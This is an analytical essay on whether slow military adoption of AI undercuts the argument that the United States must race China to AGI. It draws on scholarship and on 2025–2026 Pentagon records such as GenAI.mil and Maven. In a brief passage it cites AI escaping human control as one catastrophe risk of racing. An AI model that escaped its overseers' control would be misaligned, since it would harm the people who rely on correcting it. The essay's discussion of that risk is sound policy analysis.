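# What slow military adoption of AI implies for the argument that states must race to AGI

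## The argument that states must race to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and authors differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly all cognitive fields. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given date, and laboratories in the United States and China build nearly all of them.

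Since about 2024, a number of American officials, company heads and analysts have argued that the United States must reach AGI before China does, as a matter of national security. The race argument is the general claim that a state must speed up its AI development to reach AGI before its rivals. It rests on the expectation that the first state to have AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Critics reply that armed forces take years or decades to turn a new technology into usable power, so a lead in the laboratory need not become a lead in war. That reply addresses only one part of the race argument, so it helps to separate the parts first.

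### Four premises

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the argument, although it argues against it. The paper defines an actor as racing when its decisions about AI development are driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before anyone else. Such an actor avoids anything that slows its own laboratories and tries to slow its rivals'. The paper identifies four assumptions on which the argument for racing depends.

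1. AGI, or some other very powerful form of AI, is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not has a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A state's security and prosperity depend crucially on which actor gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is racing to AGI too, or probably will.

If all four premises hold, a state has strong reason to race unless it has stronger reasons not to. The first makes the matter urgent, since few people would reorganise national policy around a technology fifty years off. The third is usually expressed as a fear that an authoritarian state would use its advantage to make its rule permanent and worldwide. The argument relies most on the second. The reasoning is that AGI can automate most or all labour, that large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up economic and technological progress enormously, and that economic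 and technological superiority leads to military superiority.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the resulting situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. If one state races alone, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If neither races, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), so both race and each gets 2.

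Their first objection is that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, through AI that escapes control, misuse, preventive war or nuclear instability. They therefore cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. That is still more than 0, so racing is still the better move against a rival who races, though they add that some of these risks may be worse than a rival's domination, which would reverse the order. Their case thus depends largely on their other objections, that a state can influence whether its rival races and that the second premise may be false. The 0 in the table assumes that the loser is dominated. If the winner gains no decisive advantage, the loser can catch up in time. In that case they don't call the competition a race, because a race needs a finishing line, which competition over GDP, for example, doesn't have.

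To present the view fairly, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe other arguments that proponents make. If AGI will cure diseases and make people richer, it is better to have it sooner. Safety researchers may need advanced AI systems both to study and to help with their research, in which case slowing AI development would also slow safety work. And once AI systems can do AI research, each advance may speed up the next, which is called an intelligence explosion. This matters most for the military question because an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one.

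### Aschenbrenner's case

The fullest version of the race argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He worked at OpenAI until it dismissed him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he then launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he has a financial stake in the forecast.

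He begins with trend lines. According to the abstract of a talk he gave that September, on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Situational Awareness* (2024), computing power and algorithmic efficiency are each growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. He adds gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out work. He compares the four-year advance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. A second step of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

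In the next step of the argument, AGIs take over AI research. The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates that automated researchers could compress ten years of algorithmic progress into less than one, a gain of five or more orders of magnitude in effective computing power. It considers whether too little computing power for experiments, tasks that still need humans, or ideas becoming harder to find might prevent this, and judges that none of them would definitively slow the process. The predicted outcome is superintelligence, perhaps within a year or so of AGI.

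Aschenbrenner imagines the same labour then going into weapons, with billions of automated scientists and engineers developing a century's worth of military technology in under a decade. He compares this to an army going from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that. Meanwhile, robots would automate physical labour and factories would multiply, so the leading state would surpass its rivals in production as well as research.

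He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead does in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and time to dig in. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He estimates that the coalition's technology, including guided munitions, early stealth and better sensors, was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He writes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give as large a military advantage.

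If a century of progress in military technology fits into a decade, a lead of two or three years becomes a lead of 20 or 30, like the coalition's in the Gulf War. But the coalition's lead consisted of weapons that its members had already built, bought and trained with, whereas a lead in superintelligence is at first a lead in research. The comparison holds only if production, procurement and training speed up about as much as invention does, and Aschenbrenner says much more about invention. He does mention "the many frictions that could slow things down", but argues that even without godlike advances, older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed within years. He thinks the advantage would probably be enough even to destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent.

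Another version of the argument assumes a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a lead of "mere months" could be decisive because months might separate human-level AI from something far beyond it. The first superintelligences might then be enough to defeat a rival before anyone had deployed them widely, through hacking that shuts down the rival's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, or new bioweapons. This version depends far less on the armed forces adopting AI than the Gulf War version does, so slow military adoption is a weaker objection to it.

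Aschenbrenner also values a lead because it would give the United States time for safety. With a two-year lead, the country could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe, which it could not do with a lead of two months. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close, since either side could gain so much by breaking out of the treaty. He thinks the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear that China will lose. He also argues that an American win is not guaranteed, because China could build power stations and data centres faster and, at the security standards of 2024, could steal the algorithms or the finished models.

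Other people hold much the same view. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine and documents it with quotations from Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and others. The paper contrasts it with the replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to automate a great deal of work without ever enabling one actor to prevail over all others. The argument from slow military adoption falls somewhere between the two doctrines. One can accept it and still believe that AI will eventually transform war.

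### From essay to policy

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security side of relations with China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission proposed broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating" for items that AI development needs, which would move orders for them to the front of suppliers' queues. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report. Axios, in *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), noted a broad bipartisan appetite in Washington for outcompeting China.

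The Commission's definition of AGI covers two different levels of capability. It begins with systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, which describes parity, and ends with systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which comes close to superintelligence. The case for a decisive advantage is much stronger for superintelligence than for parity, and a programme aimed at parity might stop well short of superintelligence.

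Anthropic, which builds frontier models, made a more recent case for a lead in May 2026. Its *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips and has stopped Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so a capability released in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has done neither, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic estimated the gap at the time of writing to be "at least several months". Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them.

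Although it uses the word "race" elsewhere in the document, Anthropic cautions that the term can falsely suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's strict definition, it is therefore arguing for something milder than racing to AGI. But much of the policy is the same, including slowing the rival and widening the lead. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic says that a close contest would push companies and governments to skimp on safety, and that talks with China will go better from a position of strength.

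Anthropic claims more plainly than most other proponents that military adoption can be fast. It says that when a model gains a new capability in autonomous targeting, swarm coordination or finding software vulnerabilities, the government that controls the model can field that capability in "weeks, not years". As evidence that China's army is moving to adopt AI, Anthropic cites the army's purchases of commercial AI systems, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These purchases don't show how long the army took to get from a new model to an effective unit.

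The rest of the document is hard to reconcile with this claim. Anthropic treats adoption as a separate front of the competition, and warns that China could overcome a deficit in model quality by putting its models to use faster. In the second scenario, China does this with slightly worse models and shifts the economic and military balance of power in its favour. If fielding took only weeks for everyone, a country would gain little from being better at it. Perhaps fielding takes weeks for software that fits into systems already in service and longer for everything else, but Anthropic does not make that distinction.

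### Whether the rival is racing

The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. On 16 April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI across the board, from chips to applications, and not to achieve AGI (Chan 2026). The committee published an investigation with a different emphasis the same day. In *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), it wrote that the US and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a national security priority, and that Beijing wants to control every layer of the technology, partly to strengthen its military.

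A government can want the best AI it can get, for its army among other things, without organising its policy around being first to AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's own staff describe a Chinese strategy of this sort in *Two Loops* (2026). Cheap open models spread through factories, logistics and robotics and generate data there, which may compound into advantages even if American models stay ahead on benchmarks. So there is decent evidence that China is seeking AI power, but much less that it is racing to AGI. This would not reassure Aschenbrenner, who argued that the Chinese government had yet to recognise the importance of AGI and would race once it did.

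### What scholars mean by an arms race

People often call all of this an AI arms race. The term has a narrower meaning in security studies, and Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military AI did not meet it. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which an arms race is abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic forces. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 to 25.

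Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about the rivals, but spending on AI does not meet the condition about spending. An outside estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of over $700 billion. Doubling that amount in one year would have added less than one percentage point to the growth of the whole budget. The figure is old, and a share of the budget is only indirect evidence about growth, but it shows that AI was then far from driving an arms race in Wallace's sense.

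He also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon, and that most of the money going into it is private and unrelated to arms. He still expects large rewards for states that adopt it early, as there were for the early industrialisers, but thinks the larger ones may come from the civilian economy. He sees a security dilemma between states, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. This can still be dangerous, for example if armed forces rush systems into service before testing them.

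Scharre's point does not refute the race argument. Aschenbrenner and the Commission are describing a race for a general technology that they expect to yield military power later. Companies largely pay for this race, so defence budgets can look normal while it is under way. But the distinction shows that the argument depends most on the step from AGI to military power. In an arms race each side acquires weapons, whereas the winner of a race to AGI acquires a capability that somebody still has to turn into weapons, in quantity, with trained people and workable plans for using them.

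Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the second premise on this point. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think states are rather unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. The integration lag is the time between when an AI capability exists and when a military can use it effectively. Anthropic puts it at weeks for some capabilities, while Aschenbrenner's main scenario allows a few years. One can accept the rest of the proponents' argument, including that AGI is close and that China wants it, and still ask what armed forces would have to do in that time and whether they could do it.

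## Why military use lags behind AI capability

Between the release of an AI model and a change in the way an army fights, many people have to do different kinds of work. The integration lag is the time all of this takes. It has five stages:

1. A company releases a model, to everyone or to selected customers.
2. Officials authorise the model for military networks, some of them classified, and settle the terms of use.
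3. Personnel get access to it and learn what it can do.
4. Units use it in operations, for example to find targets or plan supplies.
5. The armed forces change their doctrine (the official guidance on how to fight), their training and their force structure (the kinds and numbers of units they keep) to take advantage of it.

The stages overlap and don't always come in this order. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company had restricted how the military could use its model, Claude. Less than 24 hours later the US military reportedly used Claude at the start of its operations against Iran, as Sullivan recounts in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026).

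"The military uses AI" can therefore be true at one stage and false at the next. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives examples. A defence official told him that in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthis, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The Pentagon launched the Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but units received drones without new doctrine for using them.

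The Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find and process targets, has got further, reaching the stage of operational use without much change in doctrine or force structure. An official cited by Steckler said that computer vision raised the number of targets Maven's operators could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures measure speed but don't show whether the targets were the right ones. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, yet Steckler judges that such systems have neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights.

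### Money and organisational change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, set out adoption-capacity theory in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* to explain why some armed forces complete the last stage and others don't. According to the theory, how fast a military innovation spreads and who gains from it depend on how much money it requires and how much the organisation has to change.

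Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies the theory to AI. The financial side depends on the cost of the hardware and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational side depends on whether the innovation disrupts what a force regards as its main task or threatens the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. He also distinguishes a technological innovation from a military one, which is a significant change in how a military behaves and fights.

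Horowitz's example is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world at using battleships, and at first they valued the carrier almost entirely for launching spotter planes for those battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship, and they realised that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield with its own striking power. Even once everyone understood this, carrier operations were hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. When Horowitz wrote, China had been working on them for two decades and was only starting to become competent, because launching and recovering aircraft at sea and coordinating the ship with the rest of a fleet are very difficult. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, most countries preferred to counter carriers with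 submarines and anti-ship missiles.

Britain had aircraft carriers first, but two other navies made better use of them. This is good evidence that a lead in invention need not become a lead in power, but nuclear weapons, another of Horowitz's cases, were different. They cost an enormous amount but required little organisational change, and even a crude bomb gave its owner great power, so the lag was much shorter for a state that could pay for one. A lot therefore depends on whether AGI would be more like the carrier or the bomb. Aschenbrenner's fast scenario, in which the first superintelligences shut down a rival's forces by hacking, is closer to the bomb, while his Gulf War comparison is closer to the carrier.

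Horowitz's distinction between easy and hard uses of AI has held up well. He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one constrained task, and warned that his theory needed adapting to such an early-stage technology. He considered Project Maven, the programme behind today's targeting system, relatively easy to adopt, because analysing drone video automatically does not threaten any high-status job or change how the services operate. Replacing small numbers of expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would be much harder, since it could change which careers lead to the top. Eight years later, Maven is in heavy use, and the big changes to force structure have yet to happen.

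The financial barrier has fallen since then, at least for software. The Belfer Center points out that smaller states can now license a company's model for military use instead of paying to train their own. For them, organisational change is probably now the larger obstacle.

### The capacity to spread a technology

AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike a carrier. Such technologies keep improving, have uses in nearly every part of an armed force and the economy behind it, and bring benefits that depend on changes in the technologies around them. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The main gains came only after they rebuilt their plants to give each machine its own motor.

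Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies have broad effects on armed forces, but that these effects arrive slowly and some come indirectly, through higher productivity in the industries that supply the military. Electricity, for example, took many decades to spread across all the branches of the armed forces. Inventors developed the electric dynamo and the steam turbine generator in the 1870s and 1880s. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, and its military uses were still multiplying between the wars, in wireless, searchlights, submarine propulsion and the aiming of guns.

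They also argue that countries with a strong civilian industry in a technology gain the most from it. In 1904 the Russian military pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia's electrical industry was weak, and its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russian forces therefore could not take full advantage of electricity, while British forces could. Ding calls the belief that the inventor of a technology gets the power the "innovation fallacy". In his view, the capacity to spread a technology decides who gains a military advantage from it.

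Horowitz thought it possible that commercial AI would spread quickly to armed forces around the world and leave little reward for being first. Ding and Dafoe reply that countries that are behind do not inevitably catch up, because a military cannot buy a whole economy's engineers and infrastructure along with the technology. Neither view supports the idea that the country that invents the technology wins at once, but if Ding and Dafoe are right, a country with a strong industrial base could gain a lasting advantage.

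Unlike electricity, AGI could by definition do much of the work needed to put it to use, including designing equipment, writing the software that connects it and preparing training courses. This could make the lag considerably shorter than it was for electricity. AGI would do less to speed up the building of factories or to make officers trust a system they have not yet seen work.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

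The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about the civilian economy in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define invention as the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation as the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption increases. In military terms, the method behind a frontier model is an invention, Maven is an innovation, and a force that has reorganised itself around AI has gone through diffusion.

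Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, as electricity did. They say their argument applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because AI's effects come from deployment. If they are right, an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would not produce an equally fast change outside it.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption is slow partly because testing often misses how a system will behave in use. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which a doctor would do only after suspecting an infection. Another reason the paper gives is that people take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but their use amounted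 to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has surely grown in the two years since, but a count of soldiers with access to a chatbot can likewise overstate how much they use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. People who cite them for the claim that armed forces will adopt AI slowly are therefore applying the theory to a case it excludes.

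### Eight barriers in the American military

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer and now a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, studied the military directly, interviewing defence officials, engineers and members of the Ukrainian forces. He uses autonomous drones as his main example and sorts the obstacles to adoption into eight kinds.

| Barrier | How it slows adoption |
|---|---|
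| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the computers, sensors and batteries that reliable autonomy requires. |
| Cultural inertia | Officers who built their careers on existing equipment resist systems that would displace it. |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Pentagon buys through slow procedures that decades of attempted reform have barely improved. |
| Political obstacles | Members of Congress protect old programmes that provide jobs, while some technology workers and campaign groups oppose military AI. |
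| Industrial challenges | The United States lacks the factories to make drones in large numbers and depends on China for many parts. |
| Testing and evaluation | Proving that a system works can take years, as with the Fire Scout unmanned helicopter, which first flew about a year after its 2012 contract but was not ready for operations until 2019. |
| Integration complexities | Units have to fit new systems into their training, supply, airspace and radio frequencies. |
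| Oversight constraints | Human commanders have to approve missions and the use of force, which limits how fast machines can act. |

Steckler acknowledges that drones are among the hardest cases for military adoption. A planning tool that runs on existing computers needs no drone factory, costs less to test and, if it is not lethal, faces lighter oversight. He still expects cultural resistance and integration problems to slow the adoption of such tools, because people will use them only as far as they trust them.

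He illustrates the pace of ordinary change with the Army's fitness test. In 2013 the Army set out to replace its old test of push-ups, sit-ups and a run. It tried out a six-event version in 2017 and made it official in 2022. The problems continued, Congress got involved, and the Army established another new test in June 2025. No war depended on the fitness test, so this is a poor forecast of how long AI adoption will take. But the change required no technical breakthrough or new industry, and a very large organisation still took twelve years to settle on a new routine.

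Militaries can buy a weapon much faster. Steckler also describes LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that a small American company copied from an Iranian design. The company won the contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

His other main case shows how an armed force can own a technology for years without benefiting from it. In 2006 an Army task force in Iraq paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The colonel in command said missions succeeded 80 percent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 percent when they worked together. In 2014 the Army began putting Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command, partly to make up for the loss of an old scout helicopter. But the Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in some of the weather that Apaches could handle. Apache crews were already busy and had little attention to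 spare for a drone poorly connected to their cockpit.

Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. But the Army rewarded persistence and gave junior leaders few ways to report that the idea was failing, so it kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron the top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme, the Army was still publishing papers that praised it.

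The failure was partly technical because the Shadow was an old drone and wrong for the job, though infantry brigades had valued it for surveillance. Steckler mainly criticises the Army for treating the drone as an accessory for helicopter pilots and never asking whether drones called for a different way of fighting. The Royal Navy had similarly treated the carrier as an accessory to the battleship.

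### The objection that military AI is abnormal

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, thinks the theory of slow diffusion fails for armed forces. He calls military AI "abnormal" because the pressures that make companies cautious are weak in the military, and some are reversed. A hospital can wait for better evidence before it uses a new tool, but a military that waits may face an enemy that already uses it, so even a small advantage is worth pursuing early. In its AI Acceleration Strategy, the Pentagon tells its staff that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". It also orders a review of resources for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI.

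Sullivan adds that other people bear most of the losses when military AI goes wrong. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and taxpayers will pay for any that fail. In war, the harm can fall on civilians. With the help of AI tools called Lavender and Habsora, Israeli forces went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Sullivan argues that this could greatly increase civilian deaths even if every target was lawful, because the legal test for expected harm to civilians applies to each strike separately.

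He also argues that secrecy hides failures. A judge can notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but outsiders cannot check how often Lavender was wrong, because the data are classified and the facts on a battlefield are often unclear to everyone.

Sullivan's evidence is convincing for access and some operational uses, but much weaker for changes in doctrine and force structure. Many of his examples are chatbots and targeting software, which Horowitz's theory predicts armed forces will adopt easily. An order to adopt AI quickly also does not show that units have done so. Secrecy works against his conclusion too, because an organisation that hides its failures is slow to correct them. The Army's decade with the Shadow is an example. With weak feedback, armed forces may deploy AI sooner but take longer to use it well.

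Unlike most businesses, militaries face an enemy who is trying to make the technology fail. American marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and both sides in Ukraine use decoys and smokescreens. Ding and Dafoe also mention that firms compete in a market, whereas military units share a mission and draw on one main budget, so a unit that adopts a technology badly does not go out of business.

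The general theory probably applies well to changes in doctrine, training and force structure, and armed forces in peacetime may be even slower than firms to make them. It applies poorly to software that speeds up a job people already do. Anthropic's claim that governments can field new capabilities in "weeks, not years" could be right about putting a new model into Maven but wrong about building a force around drone swarms. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War depends on the slower kind of change.

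## How long the lag is now

The American record for 2025 and 2026 is good enough to estimate roughly how long some of these stages take. Most intervals in the table start from an announcement, because officials seldom say when the forces received a particular version of a model.

| Stage | Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | One security approval for a government network | Start of the process | Approval | Up to 12 to 18 months |
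| Access | ChatGPT on the Pentagon's AI portal | Announcement, 9 February 2026 | First use, 31 August 2026 | 203 days |
| Access | Grok on the same portal | Announcement, 12 January 2026 | First use, 31 August 2026 | 231 days |
| Operational use | Claude in the Maven targeting system | Announcement, November 2024 | Reported use against Iran, 28 February 2026 | At most 16 months |
| Operational use | Maven as a whole | Start of the project, 2017 | The same campaign | About 9 years |
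| Force structure | Autonomous Warfare Command | Proposal, 2 October 2026 | None yet | Unfinished after 2 months |

### Getting a model onto the network

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was available from the first day. Officials said Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

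Staff could first use Grok on the portal on 31 August, 231 days after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that he made the announcement at a SpaceX event in January, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) dates the event to 12 January. The lag is 265 days if counted from the opening of the portal, when officials first said Grok was coming.

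ChatGPT took 203 days from its announcement on 9 February to reach GenAI.mil. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in mid-June OpenAI was still planning to have it there in July. MeriTalk's article on the February announcement, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, lists Grok as already on the portal, but staff could not use Grok until more than six months later. Anyone who dates military adoption from press releases will often date it too early.

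Both models have clearance for sensitive but unclassified data. According to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, the Pentagon expects people to use them for work such as planning and policy documents, logistics and market research. So the 231-day lag is for office work, and we can't infer from it how long Grok would take to reach a battlefield.

Three days before the Grok announcement, Hegseth signed the AI Acceleration Strategy (2026) of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In it he wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He ordered its chief digital and AI office to arrange with companies to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models.

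Grok took more than seven times that long, but this doesn't quite show a breach of the rule. Hegseth's 30 days start when a company releases a model, and most of Grok's wait was probably spent bringing in a new supplier. A new version from a supplier already on the portal could arrive much faster. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it does, because reports of the launches give product names such as "ChatGPT Mil" and "Grok for Government" but not the model versions inside them, which leaves no release date to count from.

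The slowest step seems to be the authority to operate, a certification that a system is secure enough for a government network. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, a single authorisation takes 12 to 18 months, which suits software that rarely changes. Frontier models change every few months, so a model that went through the whole process separately would be out of date by the time it was approved. Accrediting a Pentagon computing facility takes 6 to 18 months, or more than two years for classified or complex systems. An engineer can also wait most of a year for a security clearance.

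The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave a similar figure in September 2026. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes him as saying that the path from a first call for proposals to an authority to operate "could be 18 months", although choosing a supplier had gone from months to "single-digit days". Contracting has therefore sped up far more than certification. His office is now trying AI agents on the compliance paperwork, a small example of AI shortening its own integration lag.

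The strategy's other deadlines have a mixed record. Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", including one on new ways of fighting with AI and one on AI agents for managing battles. He gave them six months, until 9 July, to hold first demonstrations with their intended users. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon missed that deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. GenAI.mil is one of the seven, and the one for which officials regularly publish figures.

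FPRI (2026), a foreign policy think tank, expected the strategy to spread AI across the whole department, because Hegseth also ordered every service, command and agency to name three more projects within 30 days. That may still happen. But this was the Pentagon's third AI acceleration strategy in four years, and Hegseth had to use it to demand data catalogues that a May 2021 memo had already required from the services. Without those data, AI systems are not much use in operations.

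President Trump has since added his own deadlines. War on the Rocks reports that his national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 again called for new models within a month. He also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to revise procurement so that models from several companies could be added quickly, closing the gap with what the public can use, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). These orders suggest he thinks the forces still lack the latest models.

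### Counting users

GenAI.mil passed one million unique users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Smith's *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (2026) put the total at 1.3 million in May, and Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) put it at nearly 1.7 million at the start of July. At the end of August it was only a little over 1.7 million. ChatGPT and Grok were then added to the platform, and by 24 September an official claimed more than two million users in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

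If these figures are comparable, more people used the portal in one week of September than had ever used it by the end of August. The new models may explain that, since many people already knew ChatGPT from using it at home, or the Pentagon may have changed how it counts users.

It is not always clear what AI usage figures count. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Department of War said that just over 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once in its first six months. Unless many people were using other AI tools, both figures can be true only if almost everyone who had ever logged in was doing so daily. Michael probably meant users rather than daily users. In June he also compared the 1.5 million with 80,000 users "in December", but in May he had dated the 80,000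 to a year earlier.

Some of the growth may also come from reclassifying existing users. In June the Pentagon moved an existing search tool, GAMECHANGER, onto GenAI.mil. People who keep using it may now count as users of the new portal even though their work has not changed.

Officials claim that the portal has cut many tasks "from months to days". According to BGR, early users told reporters that it was good for memos, slides and award packages, and some doubted it could do much more. In December DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had launched it without comprehensive guides or formal training. Two million people is most of the workforce, so the Pentagon has expanded access very fast. But the number of users doesn't show how many officers use Gemini to plan campaigns and how many only draft memos with it.

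### Maven and the campaign against Iran

Project Maven is the best-documented case of operational use. The Pentagon founded it in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with computer vision. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the project has since become a system that puts detections from many sources on one map, ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike a target, and lets the user order the strike.

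The system was working in exercises about seven years after the project began. In 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's main targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But War on the Rocks cites evaluations by the same corps in which Maven correctly identified 60 percent of objects in 2024, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. No newer figure is public, so nobody outside the programme knows whether the gap has closed.

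Wider use came soon after. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract with Palantir that at first covered five of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field. A year later it raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). By September 2026 all the combatant commands were using Maven, which Stanley said had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

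Claude was a late addition. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring it to classified networks, where it was the first frontier model. It was reportedly used 16 months later, on the first day of the war with Iran. That is an upper limit on the lag, because units may have been using it in Maven well before the war drew reporters' attention.

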